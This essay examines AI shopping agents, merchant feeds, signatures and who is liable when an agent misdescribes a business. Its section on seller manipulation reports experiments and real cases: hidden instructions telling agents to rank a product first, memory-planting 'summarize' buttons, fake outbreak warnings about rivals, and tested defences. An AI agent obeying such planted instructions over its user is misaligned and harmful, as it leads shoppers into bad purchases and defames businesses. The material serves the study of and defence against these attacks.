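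UCP offers a more direct remedy by letting a shop attach a warning to a product. UCP's *Catalog Capability* gives "final sale" as an example. The agent's platform must display the warning's text. If the shop marks the warning as a disclosure, the platform must show it next to the product and may not hide it. In the version described in UCP's *Catalog*, shops can also attach return terms to particular products in the search results. A platform that followed these rules would have told the raincoat shopper about the policy before the purchase.

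### Who checks the entries

Google checks the price, availability and condition in a merchant's feed against the merchant's website. *Allow Merchant Center to update product information automatically* explains that Google's software reads the product page, using schema.org markup where it can, and corrects details that don't match. If the feed gives a price of $4 and the page gives $3, Google shows $3. The feature is on by default but doesn't cover every product. Google has also warned merchants that it may suspend their accounts if too many of their products appear to be listed inaccurately.

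This check finds careless mistakes, but it is a poor defence against dishonesty because the merchant wrote both the feed and the page. It doesn't cover return policies, and its rules on stock are loose. Google treats a coat on backorder as matching "in stock", so a shopper may see that label on a coat the shop is still waiting to receive. OpenAI does not describe a comparable routine check, but merchants agree to help resolve discrepancies between their feeds and websites when OpenAI asks, under the merchant terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 3 June.

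Feeds also go out of date. OpenAI's *Get Started* recommends sending the whole feed once a day and updates in between. If a small shop sends only the daily file, a coat that sells out at noon may remain listed as "in stock" until the next morning. Entering a sale's end date does not change the price on that date, so the merchant has to send the new price.

UCP shortens the delay because the agent asks the shop for its current terms. UCP's specification advises platforms not to reuse an answer in a later session without checking it again. Even a fresh answer about price or stock is not a commitment, because the checkout determines the final price and availability. That protects a shop whose price has just changed, but a shopper who has delegated the whole purchase may never look at the checkout.

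### Does structured data make answers more accurate?

Nobody appears to have published a large test of whether agents describe businesses more accurately when those businesses supply structured data. The evidence consists of small tests of schema.org markup, mostly by search marketers, and the results conflict.

Mark Williams-Cook invented a T-shirt company and put its address only in a page's hidden code, in deliberately invalid markup. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT & Perplexity Treat Structured Data As Text On A Page* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity both found the address and repeated it. Williams-Cook concluded that they had read the markup as ordinary text rather than as structured data.

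Julio Guevara got the opposite result with two pages about a made-up product, one with the details in both visible text and markup and the other with them only in markup. He tried hundreds of prompts with Gemini and ChatGPT, which could give the price, colours and product number only for the page with visible text, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Structured Data Does Not Help With Visibility In AI Search*. The marketing firm DEJAN saw no sign that markup reached GPT-5 through its browsing tool, but its evidence came partly from ChatGPT's own account of what it had received. *Schema Markup & LLM Information Retrieval*, an anonymous test, found that Gemini 3 Pro did use the markup, correctly answering red and black when the visible text mentioned only "multiple colors".

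The most likely explanation is that only some tools strip the hidden code from a page before the model receives it. A merchant cannot tell which kind of tool a shopper's agent uses, so it should put anything important in the visible text as well. The systems in Williams-Cook's test also repeated a false address that no human visitor to the page would have seen, so a dishonest shop could give agents different information from what it shows its customers.

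Feeds avoid part of this uncertainty because the provider receives each value directly instead of having to find it on a page. OpenAI is well placed to measure how often ChatGPT's product answers agree with merchants' feeds, but it does not appear to have published any figures.

### Who answers for a wrong entry

Under OpenAI's terms, the merchant warrants that its information is and will remain "complete, correct and current". Read literally, this means Puddle Lane breaks its promise whenever it has sold its last coat but not yet updated the feed. The merchant also agrees to cover OpenAI's losses and legal costs from claims that outsiders bring related to the merchant's content. OpenAI limits its own total liability to $1,000.

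If Puddle Lane had wrongly entered that it accepts returns, this division would be reasonable, since only the shop knew the truth. But suppose the entry was correct and ChatGPT turned it into "free returns". The terms allow OpenAI to modify the merchant's content, and OpenAI could argue that a shopper's claim about the altered text is still "related to" that content. Puddle Lane would have a good answer, because California law governs the terms and courts there usually look for clear wording before they make one party pay for another's active negligence. But the shop would have to argue this in arbitration in San Francisco, where the loser pays the winner's reasonable legal fees.

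A merchant that submits a feed may end up with weaker rights than one that doesn't. If ChatGPT falsely told shoppers that Puddle Lane sold counterfeit coats, a shop that had never accepted the terms could sue for all its losses. If the shop had accepted them, OpenAI could argue that the $1,000 limit applied and that the shop had waived its right to an injunction requiring changes to ChatGPT. The shop could reply that the terms cover its feed, not accusations that ChatGPT makes up. California law also prevents a company from excluding liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. But the Munich publishers got their injunction without having to deal with any of these arguments.

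The shopper cannot enforce the merchant's promise of accuracy, because the terms exclude third-party beneficiaries. OpenAI also does not promise the merchant that it will repeat the data correctly.

Google's *Shopify Merchant Addendum* covers purchases inside Google's services, such as AI Mode. It makes the merchant the seller of record and responsible for supplying the price, stock status and any legally required notices. Google accepts no responsibility for "any issues related to an order". The merchant's return policy applies, but technical and space restrictions may limit how Google displays it. If Google left out "final sale" for lack of space, the shopper might face the same problem as the one who bought the raincoat through Amazon. The addendum settles responsibility only between Google and the merchant, so it would not by itself defeat the shopper's claim against Google.

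Companies that pass feeds along also protect themselves from liability. Channel3's *AI Product Distribution Terms* make merchants solely responsible for the accuracy of their data, even though Channel3 may write "supplemental or optimized" product data for them. If Channel3 added a false claim that a coat was fireproof, the merchant could argue that the claim was never part of its data.

### Declarations, signatures and attestations

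A bare declaration is a statement backed only by where the agent found it. A declaration on Puddle Lane's own website probably comes from Puddle Lane, but if it has passed through a distributor, a marketplace and a provider, any of them may have changed it.

A digital signature can reveal such changes. The shop keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key in its UCP profile. Its software calculates a short code, called a digest, from the contents of a message and signs the digest with the private key. The agent calculates the digest again and uses the public key to check the signature. The check fails if somebody has changed "final sale" to "free returns" along the way. It can't detect a lie in the shop's original message, because the signature shows only who sent the message and that nobody has altered it.

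UCP makes the same distinction for the names of its technical features, where linking a name to a web domain "establishes provenance only". Product descriptions often lack even proof of provenance. UCP's *Message Signatures* requires signatures on the notifications a shop sends to a platform and recommends them for completed checkouts, but makes them optional for catalogue queries. Signatures on agent cards are also optional.

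Signatures are more useful when the parties later disagree about who introduced an error. In UCP's extension for purchases by autonomous agents, the shop signs the checkout terms, and the buyer's side then signs a mandate containing those signed terms. The mandate is meant to be lasting evidence of consent, and Puddle Lane could use it to prove what terms it had offered at checkout. But the mandate does not record what the agent told the shopper earlier, so a provider that wants to settle disputes fairly would have to keep a record of that too.

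An attestation is a statement about a party by someone else, and a verifiable credential is a digital attestation. For example, a state licensing board could sign a statement that Acme holds a roofing licence, and an agent could check the signature and whether the board had since withdrawn the licence. A legal entity identifier is a 20-character code for a company. An accredited issuer checks the company's details against official records before assigning the code, and the company has to renew it every year. The code establishes which company Acme is, but it doesn't show whether Acme repairs roofs well.

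OpenAI's product feed has no field for either. Work on attestations for agents themselves is at an early stage. *A2A Trust* (Trujillo, 2026) proposes that a certificate authority sign the templates operators use to create agents, so that others can trace an agent's origin. The proposal is one person's draft, not an adopted standard, and knowing an agent's origin would not show that its statements are true.

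Attesters make mistakes too. Dun & Bradstreet, an independent third party, wrongly reported that Greenmoss Builders was bankrupt. An attestation is more reliable when the attester has checked the particular fact and is liable for carelessness.

Attestations may also do little about mixed identity unless the damaging source uses the same identifier. A court record of the fraud suit would usually give the defendant's name and address but not its legal entity identifier. Simply stating its address could therefore help the local Acme more, because the agent could see that the defendant is two states away. But a company that really was being sued could publish a false address to avoid the match, so an address confirmed by the licensing board would be better.

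### What a business can describe for itself

Self-declaration works best for facts that the business decides. Puddle Lane sets its own prices, opening hours and return policy, so nobody else is a better source for them, and its customers soon notice if it doesn't keep to them. Many of the errors in Amazon's Buy for Me listings were about facts like these.

Self-description is less suitable for materials and safety features. A shop may know better than anyone whether a coat is waterproof, but it also gains by exaggerating. An agent could start with the shop's description and look for tests or complaints that contradict it.

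A business is a bad source on its safety record, the quality of its work or its disputes with customers. OpenAI's feed still accepts ratings and review counts from merchants. In 2025, OpenAI told merchants in *Key concepts* that reviews and similar data improved ranking and user trust, which gives a dishonest shop a reason to inflate its ratings and review counts. OpenAI tells shoppers that it doesn't verify reviews or ratings. Experiments have also tested whether sellers can steer agents by how they describe their own goods.

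If agents relied only on self-declarations, businesses could hide true criticism by leaving it out. The lenders that Minnesota's attorney general actually sued had little reason to mention the lawsuit in a feed. Agents therefore have to read what other people write about a business, which is where the false accusations against Wolf River Electric came from. Better feeds could greatly reduce errors about prices and returns, but they would do much less to prevent the errors that lead to defamation suits.

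A self-declaration can still help with accusations if the agent treats it as a reason to check again. Suppose Wolf River had published a statement that the attorney general had never sued it. An agent that found both the statement and the accusation could look for Wolf River on the list of defendants and, if still unsure, tell the user that the company denied the claim. The company could reply to the accusation but couldn't remove a true report.

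Many of the parties that agents describe publish nothing that would allow even this. Shopify supplies data for small online shops, but a product feed is of little use to a roofer who prices each job separately. If agents came to prefer businesses with complete declarations, roofers without them would lose work even though nobody had said anything false about them. Private individuals are in the worst position. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had no reason to publish a denial that he had murdered his children, and nobody can list in advance every crime that an AI might invent.

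## Experiments in which sellers' self-descriptions steered AI agents

A shop that writes its own description can choose words to influence the agent that reads it. Marketers call this generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing web content so that AI systems will show or recommend it. According to *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026), Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in 2024 and showed that rewriting a page could make it more prominent in AI answers. That same year, Kumar and Lakkaraju steered language models towards chosen products, and a later team did the same with the commercial services Bing Copilot and Perplexity. More recent experiments let agents choose between products and measure what the seller gains.

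Suppose a raincoat leaks at the seams. Its seller can describe the coat clearly and mention the leaks, list only its real strengths, falsely claim that it is fully waterproof, or add text telling the shopping agent to rank it first. A shopper may end up with a leaking coat in the last three cases, but the law treats selective praise, lies and hidden instructions differently.

### One seller's page in four versions

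Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, tested all four acts in one experiment. They wrote 600 shopping requests for products such as headphones, baby monitors and office chairs, with firm requirements such as a battery life of at least 30 hours. For each request, they gathered about 20 real products with their web pages and replaced the names with invented ones. They then picked three products that a good agent should not recommend. Across the requests, nearly all of these products failed a firm requirement. In each test, they rewrote one seller's page about one of the three. The agent saw the rewritten page among 22 documents, and the others often revealed the product's drawback.

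The table gives the share of cases in which the unsuitable product reached the agent's top three.

| Version of the seller's page | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| True, with the drawback stated | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| Drawback left out | 68.9% | 55.3% |
| False claim that the product meets the requirement | 44.8% | 66.0% |
| Instruction addressed to the AI | 19.2% | 21.7% |

With Gemma, a seller gained more by leaving out a short battery life than by lying about it. One possible reason is that other pages contradict a false claim but not an omission. The figures for instructions are low partly because the standard prompt already told the models to ignore instructions inside the documents, so they measure how much got past that defence.

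Wen and colleagues also tested eight lifelike pages that combined several tricks, such as a seller's page posing as an independent buyer's guide. These pages put the unsuitable product in the top three about 80% of the time with Gemma, 78% with Qwen and 91% with a third model, Devstral Small 2. With the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate rose from 4.6% to 72.6%. Gemma's first choice broke a firm requirement in 76% of cases, up from 17% with the truthful page, but its top three still included one of the best products almost as often as before (68% against 71%). A shopper who reads the whole list could therefore still choose well, but an agent that buys its first choice would usually buy an unsuitable product.

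Recognising a biased source did not necessarily stop an agent from being steered by it. Gemma labelled one page about an office chair as seller-controlled but still ranked the chair first, even though it cost more than the buyer's budget. When given the truthful page, Gemma ranked the same chair fifteenth.

A real seller might gain much less. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods on 729 products and documents. It scored each method by dividing the number of places an item rose by the largest rise possible. The six best styles of ordinary rewriting scored between 0.08 and 0.125, or about one place in a list of ten. The requests named only a type of product ("I am looking for" a type of product), so sellers had no specific requirement they could falsely claim to meet, and the main model was the small Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the evaluation script alone could also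 change a method's measured gain fivefold. Both studies show that sellers can steer models, but neither shows how many coats Puddle Lane would sell through a commercial agent.

The labels in the experiment by Wen and colleagues are also imperfect. GPT-5.5 labeled which products met which requirements, and the two people who checked a sample agreed with each other about this only 77% of the time.

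### Clear descriptions and flattering ones

A seller can gain something without lying. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that showed agents eight products of one type, such as toothpaste or phone covers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made 200 choices, with the products' positions shuffled. Another model then used the results to rewrite one product's description, with instructions not to invent features, and the agents chose 200 more times with the same shuffles.

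The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the combinations of product and model showed no statistically significant change, but a phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini. The shop had no separate product pages, and only one of the eight sellers rewrote its description. If all eight had done so, some of the gains would presumably have cancelled out.

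No advertising law forbids sellers from describing their goods well, so they do not need to justify a clear description. A fuller description might even help an agent serve its user better.

Flattery is harder to judge. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured its effect in money. They showed a model two closely matched products, added one favourable sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. This price increase measured what the sentence was worth to the seller. They stipulated that every sentence was true, and they alternated which product came first because models tend to pick the first one shown.

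With GPT-4o, a sentence stating that more than 10,000 customers had chosen the product was worth 12.9% of the price, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. A recommendation by experts was worth 19.8%. Stating the share of buyers who kept the product, rather than the share who returned it, was worth 22.3%, even though the two statements contain the same information. A warning of low stock was worth only 1.6%. The same four sentences had less effect on Claude Sonnet, where they were worth 1.8%, 1.6%, 7.6% and nothing, respectively.

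GPT-4o dates from 2024, and each category contained only six pairs of products. Rewording the shopper's request moved the largest figures by up to about eight points. The measure also depends on how sensitive a model is to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some of the praised products at more than twice the price, mainly because price barely affected its choices.

American courts call vague praise "puffery" and do not treat it as false advertising, on the theory that sensible buyers do not rely on it. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when it stood alone. Language models do seem to rely on such praise. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), Faghih, Wang and colleagues offered models pairs of software tools that differed only in their descriptions. Adding a sentence of unsupported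 praise to one description led GPT-4.1 to correctly use that tool about 4.4 times as often as the other. When the sentence also asked the model to prioritize the tool, the ratio was about 7.5, and combining several edits raised it above 11.

Those ratios are so high partly because the tools were identical, so the model had no other basis for choosing between them. Without any edits, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80% of cases and the second in 14%, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders. Still, the result undermines the reason for the puffery rule. If an agent gives weight to praise that a person would ignore, a court could reasonably ask whether the rule should protect a seller who writes the praise for agents.

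Leaving out a serious drawback can already be illegal. The FTC treats an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a point that matters to their choice. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans omissions likely to make an average consumer take a decision they otherwise wouldn't have. Both rules depend on what would mislead a typical human, and neither requires proof that a particular person was misled. A page that hides the leaking seams would mislead people and agents alike. The harder case is a seller that mentions the seams on its website, where people look, but not in the feed that agents read. A visitor to the website would have no complaint, but an agent's user might, and a court should probably ask what information reached that user.

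### False claims

In October 2025, Microsoft researchers tested false claims in a simulated market (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, *Magentic Marketplace*). Customers' agents searched for restaurants and building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' own agents, and paid. Some businesses put invented awards or reviews in their descriptions. These claims led two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to pay those businesses more, and GPT-4o was also vulnerable. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were fairly stable, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to any trick in the study.

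GPT-4.1 was easy to steer when choosing between two identical tools, but it mostly resisted fake awards in a simulated market. This may be because agents in the market could ask businesses about their menus, prices and amenities, which gave them better grounds for a choice. However, all the customers and businesses were synthetic, and the researchers ran each condition only five times.

The agents in that market also had a weakness that sellers could exploit without lying. They accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, so replying quickly often helped a seller more than offering a good price.

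A small lie about ratings could be especially profitable. In the mock shop, raising a product's average rating by 0.1 increased its chance of being bought from 10% to about 15% with Claude, 16% with Gemini and 20% with GPT-4.1. If Puddle Lane entered 4.90 instead of 4.80 in the unverified ratings field of OpenAI's feed, and a real agent reacted as GPT-4.1 did, the shop could double a 10% share of sales.

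Allouah and colleagues found that an honest "sponsored" tag lowered the same 10% chance to between 7.9% and 8.9%. Agents that penalise open advertising and reward pages that look independent give sellers a reason to disguise their advertising.

The invented hot-dog championship was a false claim of this kind outside the laboratory. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain reported that the trick took 20 minutes and that both systems repeated the story. After the article appeared, Gizmodo found that Google's answer was now that no prominent technology journalists were known to compete at eating hot dogs, and that ChatGPT no longer seemed to repeat the claim. The episode shows that providers can quickly correct one false answer that embarrasses them, but a roofer's complaint would not attract the same attention.

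The FTC can act against a seller's deceptive claim without showing that any customer was deceived. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has also banned fake reviews and company-run review sites that pose as independent, whether or not anyone believed them. Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act if a false statement in advertising deceived, or tended to deceive, a substantial part of its audience and was likely to affect purchases. When a statement is literally false, courts generally presume deception, at least if the competitor seeks an injunction.

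Lawmakers assumed that this audience consisted of people. If an agent tells a shopper that a leaking coat is waterproof, a person has received the lie and the usual rules apply. If the agent silently buys the coat, perhaps no person ever reads the word "waterproof". No American court appears to have decided whether that matters, but it probably should not. Traditionally, someone who lies to a buyer's human representative has lied to the buyer. If the law treats a program as a mere instrument of its user, as the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* does, a lie told through the program reaches the user even more directly.

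### Instructions that people do not see

An instruction to rank a product first is neither true nor false, so false-advertising law does not fit it well. Such an instruction can be far more effective than a lie. In the Microsoft simulation, when the customer's agent ran on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B, hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the business that had planted them. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the other tricks but was partly vulnerable to a more alarming version of the hidden instructions.

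Ordinary companies have begun to do something similar. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts meant to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one of the companies sold security products. Typically, a website offered a button for an AI summary of the page. The button's prompt asked the user's assistant for the summary and also told it to remember the company as a trusted source in later conversations.

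Microsoft counted attempts to plant memories but did not measure how many succeeded, how many people clicked, or whether anyone bought something as a result. A planted memory would be hard to connect to a purchase made weeks later. Microsoft noted that the effect varied by assistant and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours that others had reported in its Copilot.

These companies would have trouble arguing that they deceived only a machine, because a person clicked a button that was presented as a way to get a summary but also did something else. That looks like ordinary deception under the FTC Act.

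The law is less clear when the instruction is in a web page that only the agent reads. The FTC can also act against "unfair" practices, even if they deceive no one. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A hidden instruction that makes agents buy worse products could meet that test, since shoppers can't avoid text they never see. But only the FTC can bring such a case under the federal statute, so a competitor would need another claim, perhaps under state law. The EU directive also bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort consumers' decisions, even if they involve no lie.

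An American case, *Brookfield v. West Coast Entertainment* (1999), suggests how a court might approach such text. A federal appeals court barred a video rental chain from putting another company's trademark in page code that search engines read but visitors did not see. The court relied on the effect on people, whose search results would divert them to the chain's site. However, the claim rested on a trademark, and an instruction that mentions no rival would not infringe one.

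Criminal law has dealt with deceived machines more directly, which gives legislatures models to copy if they want to cover AI agents. Germany added an offence of computer fraud in 1986 because ordinary fraud requires a deceived person. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 covers a false representation made to a system or device "with or without human intervention", provided that the person making it acts dishonestly and intends a gain or a loss. An instruction is not normally a representation, but some of the text in the Microsoft simulation was written to look like a command from the system itself, which is a false statement about who issued it.

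### When a rival plants the falsehood

The same techniques work against a competitor. In the simulated market, one business warned customers in its description that nearby restaurants had contamination problems. Another included a fake emergency message that reported a disease outbreak at a named competitor and told agents not to contact it. GPT-4o and the two small open models were vulnerable to such text. The results do not show whether the accusation or the instruction influenced the models, although the restaurant loses the customer in both cases.

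Buecheler and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers wrote pages that made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competing ones. As more sellers used this attack, the assistants recommended all of the products less often. Each seller had a reason to attack, even though all of them would have been better off if none had.

A saboteur can post on someone else's website instead of building one. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites a finding that about 30% of the citations in AI answers to political questions led to content written by users, such as forum posts. The share may differ for questions about roofers, but anyone can accuse Acme of using banned materials on Reddit, anonymously and for free. Microsoft also warned that an assistant told to trust a site might extend that trust to strangers' comments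 on it.

The law is clearer here than for flattery or hidden instructions. Acme could sue under the Lanham Act, or for defamation or trade libel. The FTC's rule on fake reviews also appears to cover hostile reviews of a competitor. Acme would struggle to prove its case, because it would have to find out about the accusation, trace an anonymous post to the rival and, for most of these claims, show that it lost work because of the post. Someone may have read the post if it was legible to people, but if it was an instruction that only agents saw, it would again be doubtful whether anyone had published anything.

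Defences against manipulation could give saboteurs another opening. If an agent excludes businesses whose pages contain hidden instructions, a rival could plant a clumsy instruction in favour of Acme in a review on Acme's own site to get Acme excluded. A provider that penalises manipulation should therefore first check who wrote the text, or ignore the suspicious passage and leave the business in the list.

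### Defences and their costs

Wen and colleagues tested five defences that a developer could add to the agent's instructions. The best had the agent list the important claims about each product, look for evidence for and against them in all the documents, and only then rank the products. With the realistic manipulated pages, this reduced how often the unsuitable product ranked in the top three from 80% to 50% with Gemma, from 78% to 39% with Qwen, and from 91% to 73% with Devstral. All three rates remained far above those for a truthful page.

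The check improved the general quality of Gemma's and Qwen's rankings but slightly worsened Devstral's. It also makes an agent that examines about 20 products write much more before it can answer, which takes more time and computing. A shorter instruction to treat documents as evidence and preserve uncertainty took less of both but lowered the rate less, by 15 points with Gemma and 3 with Devstral.

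One intuitive defence was to ask the agents to give reasons and cite the lines supporting each recommendation. This made the unsuitable product appear more often with Qwen and Devstral, because the manipulated page supplied lines to cite. The product appeared less often with Gemma, but Gemma's rankings became much worse overall. Telling agents to disregard instructions in the documents did little, partly because the standard prompt already included this rule and partly because most of the pages relied on distorted evidence rather than instructions.

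The researchers tested these defences only on manipulated pages, so their figures do not show how often the defences would push down an honest seller.

Nimase and colleagues also measured how often filters for manipulated text wrongly flag honest descriptions. They set an AI judge so that it flagged 6% of the original descriptions, the same rate as a simple filter for promotional words. Several strong rewrites still kept most of their gain, and the judge and the word filter caught different methods of manipulation. At this rate, a marketplace with 100,000 honest listings would wrongly flag about 6,000 of them. If another 1,000 listings were manipulated, most of the flagged listings would be honest even if the filter caught every manipulated one. The experiment also assumed that a platform could replace flagged text with the original, which a marketplace may never have seen.

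Another approach is to rewrite every listing in neutral language. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object in *SCI-Defense* that this alters legitimate listings without identifying the manipulated ones. Rewriting could also misdescribe a business, as Amazon's rewritten listings may have done. Yu and colleagues instead use an AI judge to score a text for persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority and urgency. But honest advertisers use these techniques too, and a real expert's recommendation is useful information.

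Choosing a model that better resists manipulation may be the simplest defence. In Microsoft's 2025 market experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every manipulation attempt, while other models sent all their money to the manipulative seller. But none of these experiments tested the strongest models available by December 2026, and a model that resists one kind of trick may not resist another.

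### How much of the blame is the provider's?

The manipulator deserves most of the blame for a lie or a hidden instruction. It knows the truth, acts on purpose, takes the profit, and could easily prevent the harm by leaving its page alone. Providers will argue that they are victims too.

That defence is weaker for a provider that knew its agent was easy to steer. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a careless party remains liable for harm from a wrongdoer's deliberate act if the likelihood of such an act is what made its conduct careless. For example, a garage that leaves customers' keys in unlocked cars can't simply blame the thief. Microsoft has publicly described memory planting since February 2026, so it could hardly call another case unforeseeable.

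General knowledge of a problem may not be enough to establish liability for every claim. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), a federal appeals court held that eBay was not liable for helping counterfeiters merely because it knew that some of the Tiffany jewellery on its site was fake. To be liable, it had to know, or deliberately avoid knowing, which listings were fake. A provider could rely on the same reasoning if a competitor accused it of assisting a seller's false advertising. It could also cite Judge Cason's refusal to hold OpenAI liable for knowing that ChatGPT sometimes produces false information.

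In a negligence claim, by contrast, experiments like these can now supply some evidence of what a careful provider would have done. Walters lost partly because he lacked such evidence. An expert could run the provider's own agent on manipulated pages with and without an evidence check. Results from other agents would not be enough, because Gemma, Qwen and Devstral reacted so differently to the same defence.

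A customer with strong evidence of carelessness might still lose the case, because a claimant normally has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the loss. The evidence check prevented about half of the bad recommendations with Qwen, 37% with Gemma and 19% with Devstral. On those averages, a provider using Gemma could argue that its customer would probably have received the leaking coat anyway. Rerunning the same request on the same pages with the check switched on would give the customer better evidence, but this is possible only if the provider has kept the pages.

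A provider would gain little by not testing its agent, because negligence also covers what a company should have known, and outside researchers have already published the relevant results. This weakens an objection providers may raise, that this approach punishes companies for studying their own weaknesses and that some will prefer not to test if a published test can become evidence in court.

The provider's share also depends on who is suing. A shopper whose agent bought the leaking coat has a direct relationship with the provider, although the provider's terms may exclude the claim. If a rival has accused Acme of using banned materials, Acme can sue over a false statement about itself. A roofer who loses a job because a competitor invented awards has a weaker claim against the provider, because the agent said nothing about the roofer and American negligence law rarely compensates a stranger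 for a purely financial loss. The roofer would probably have to sue the competitor.

Suppose Acme proves that both the rival and the provider were responsible for $8,000 in lost profit, and a jury assigns 80% of the fault to the rival and 20% to the provider. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the provider would owe $1,600, and Acme would lose the rest if it could not find the rival. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, however, the provider could owe the whole $8,000 if it failed to protect Acme from the specific risk of an intentional wrong, and it would then have to try to recover the rival's share itself. Acme would first have to persuade the court that the provider had a duty to protect it.

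In the United States, Acme would also have to get past Section 230, which is a serious obstacle if the rival wrote the lie and the AI only repeated it. Hidden instructions are the hardest for a provider to excuse, because neither Acme nor the user can see them, while the provider decides whether its agent can treat text from a stranger's web page as a command.

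## Comparing the cases: who can prevent the error and who pays for it

A rival who plants a lie about Acme Roofing could easily have prevented the harm by not lying. Most of the errors in the cases so far did not come from a deliberate lie, and some parties could have caught them much more easily than others.

| Case | Kind of error | Who could probably have caught it most cheaply | Who paid or may have to | What notice changed |
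|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich publishers | Mixed identity, invention | Google, by comparing the text with its links | Google, under an injunction it is appealing | Google's inaction after it settled the case |
| Aachen doctor | Mixed identity | Google, once he had explained | Google, under an injunction | It supplied the missing fact |
| MacIsaac | Mixed identity | The First Nation, by asking him | Nobody; he ended his suit | It came after the cancellation |
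| Walters | Invention | The reader, who had the real complaint | Nobody; OpenAI won | He gave none, which ruled out punitive damages |
| Starbuck | Alleged invention | Google, after his letters | Undecided | It supports his claim that Google knew |
| Keene | Probably mixed identity | Google | Undecided | He says the falsehood returned a year later |
| Wolf River | Mixed identity | Google, by checking the list of defendants | Undecided | The claim reappeared eight months after the suit began |
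| Grybniak | Distortion of a true source | Google and X.AI | Undecided | He says the errors continued |
| Greenmoss | Mixed identity | Dun & Bradstreet, with a phone call | Dun & Bradstreet: $350,000 | It brought a correction |
| Ramirez | Mixed identity | TransUnion, by comparing birth dates | TransUnion, to part of the class | An earlier verdict had already warned it |
| Bobo Design Studio | Invention, outdated data | Amazon, by asking the shop | Nobody has sued | Amazon removed the products, but incomplete listings remained |
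| Grubhub's restaurants | Outdated data | Grubhub, by asking them | Grubhub, through settlements | Little, until they threatened to sue |
| Moffatt | Distortion of a true source | Air Canada | Air Canada: C$812 | Air Canada still refused the refund |

In eleven of these thirteen cases, the company that wrote or sent the statement could probably have caught the error most easily. In the other two, the reader could have resolved the question with a phone call. The reader in Walters's case made that call, but the First Nation apparently did not. Complaints have helped claimants in court more reliably than they have stopped the falsehoods.

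### Least-cost avoidance

A well-known principle in the economic analysis of law puts liability on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) cite a 1972 article by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed for this principle and apply it to AI agents. They think it favours holding providers liable, because users may not be able to tell whether an agent is defective and usually couldn't repair it even if they knew.

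Providers may object that they can't predict how people will use their agents. Gabison and Xian answer that providers and users can divide the risk by contract, once the law has made clear who is liable for what. That could work for the homeowner, who has accepted the provider's terms. But Acme has no contract with the provider, and to protect itself this way it would have to negotiate with every company whose agent might describe it. As The Volokh Conspiracy points out, the homeowner also can't waive Acme's rights by accepting a disclaimer.

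### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an agent writes 1,000,000 summaries of businesses a year, and 1,000 of them contain a false accusation. Each false accusation costs the accused business $2,000, so the businesses lose $2 million a year. The provider could prevent 80% of this harm by checking every summary at 50 cents each, or $500,000 a year.

If the provider is liable for all the harm, it will run the checks, because they reduce its total cost from $2 million to $900,000 ($500,000 for the checks and $400,000 for the remaining harm).

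Now suppose the provider is liable only for losses that occur after a firm complains. Only 10% of the firms discover the error, and half of their loss comes later, so the provider faces claims of $100,000 (100 firms at $1,000 each). Checking would reduce the claims to $20,000 but would cost $500,000, so the provider doesn't check. At least 62.5% of the firms would have to discover the error for checking to cover its cost. The provider might correct errors when firms complain, but the firms would still lose $1.9 million.

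Asking users to check is worse. At $3 per summary, they would spend $3 million to prevent at most $2 million of harm. They also have little reason to check, because the firm bears most of the loss.

So far the example favours full liability, but it leaves out true accusations. Suppose the agent's true warnings about bad businesses are worth $2.5 million a year to users, and the provider earns nothing from them. A fully liable provider then saves the most by giving no warnings, which costs it nothing. Checking the summaries and keeping the warnings would be best for everyone together, with a net gain of $1.6 million ($2.5 million minus $900,000).

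In practice a provider earns something from warnings, because people prefer an agent that tells them about a fraudulent roofer. The last column shows the least a provider would have to earn from warnings to keep giving them.

| Rule | Provider's cost without checks | Provider's cost with checks | Earnings needed to keep the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable for every false accusation | $2,000,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
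| Liable only if it did not check | $2,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Liable only after notice | $100,000 | $520,000 | $100,000 |
| Immune | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |

The second rule, a simple form of negligence, works well here. The provider checks, and it needs less income from warnings to keep offering them than it would under full liability, though the firms must absorb the remaining $400,000. But a court has to know that the check exists and is worth its cost. Walters lost partly because he offered no such evidence.

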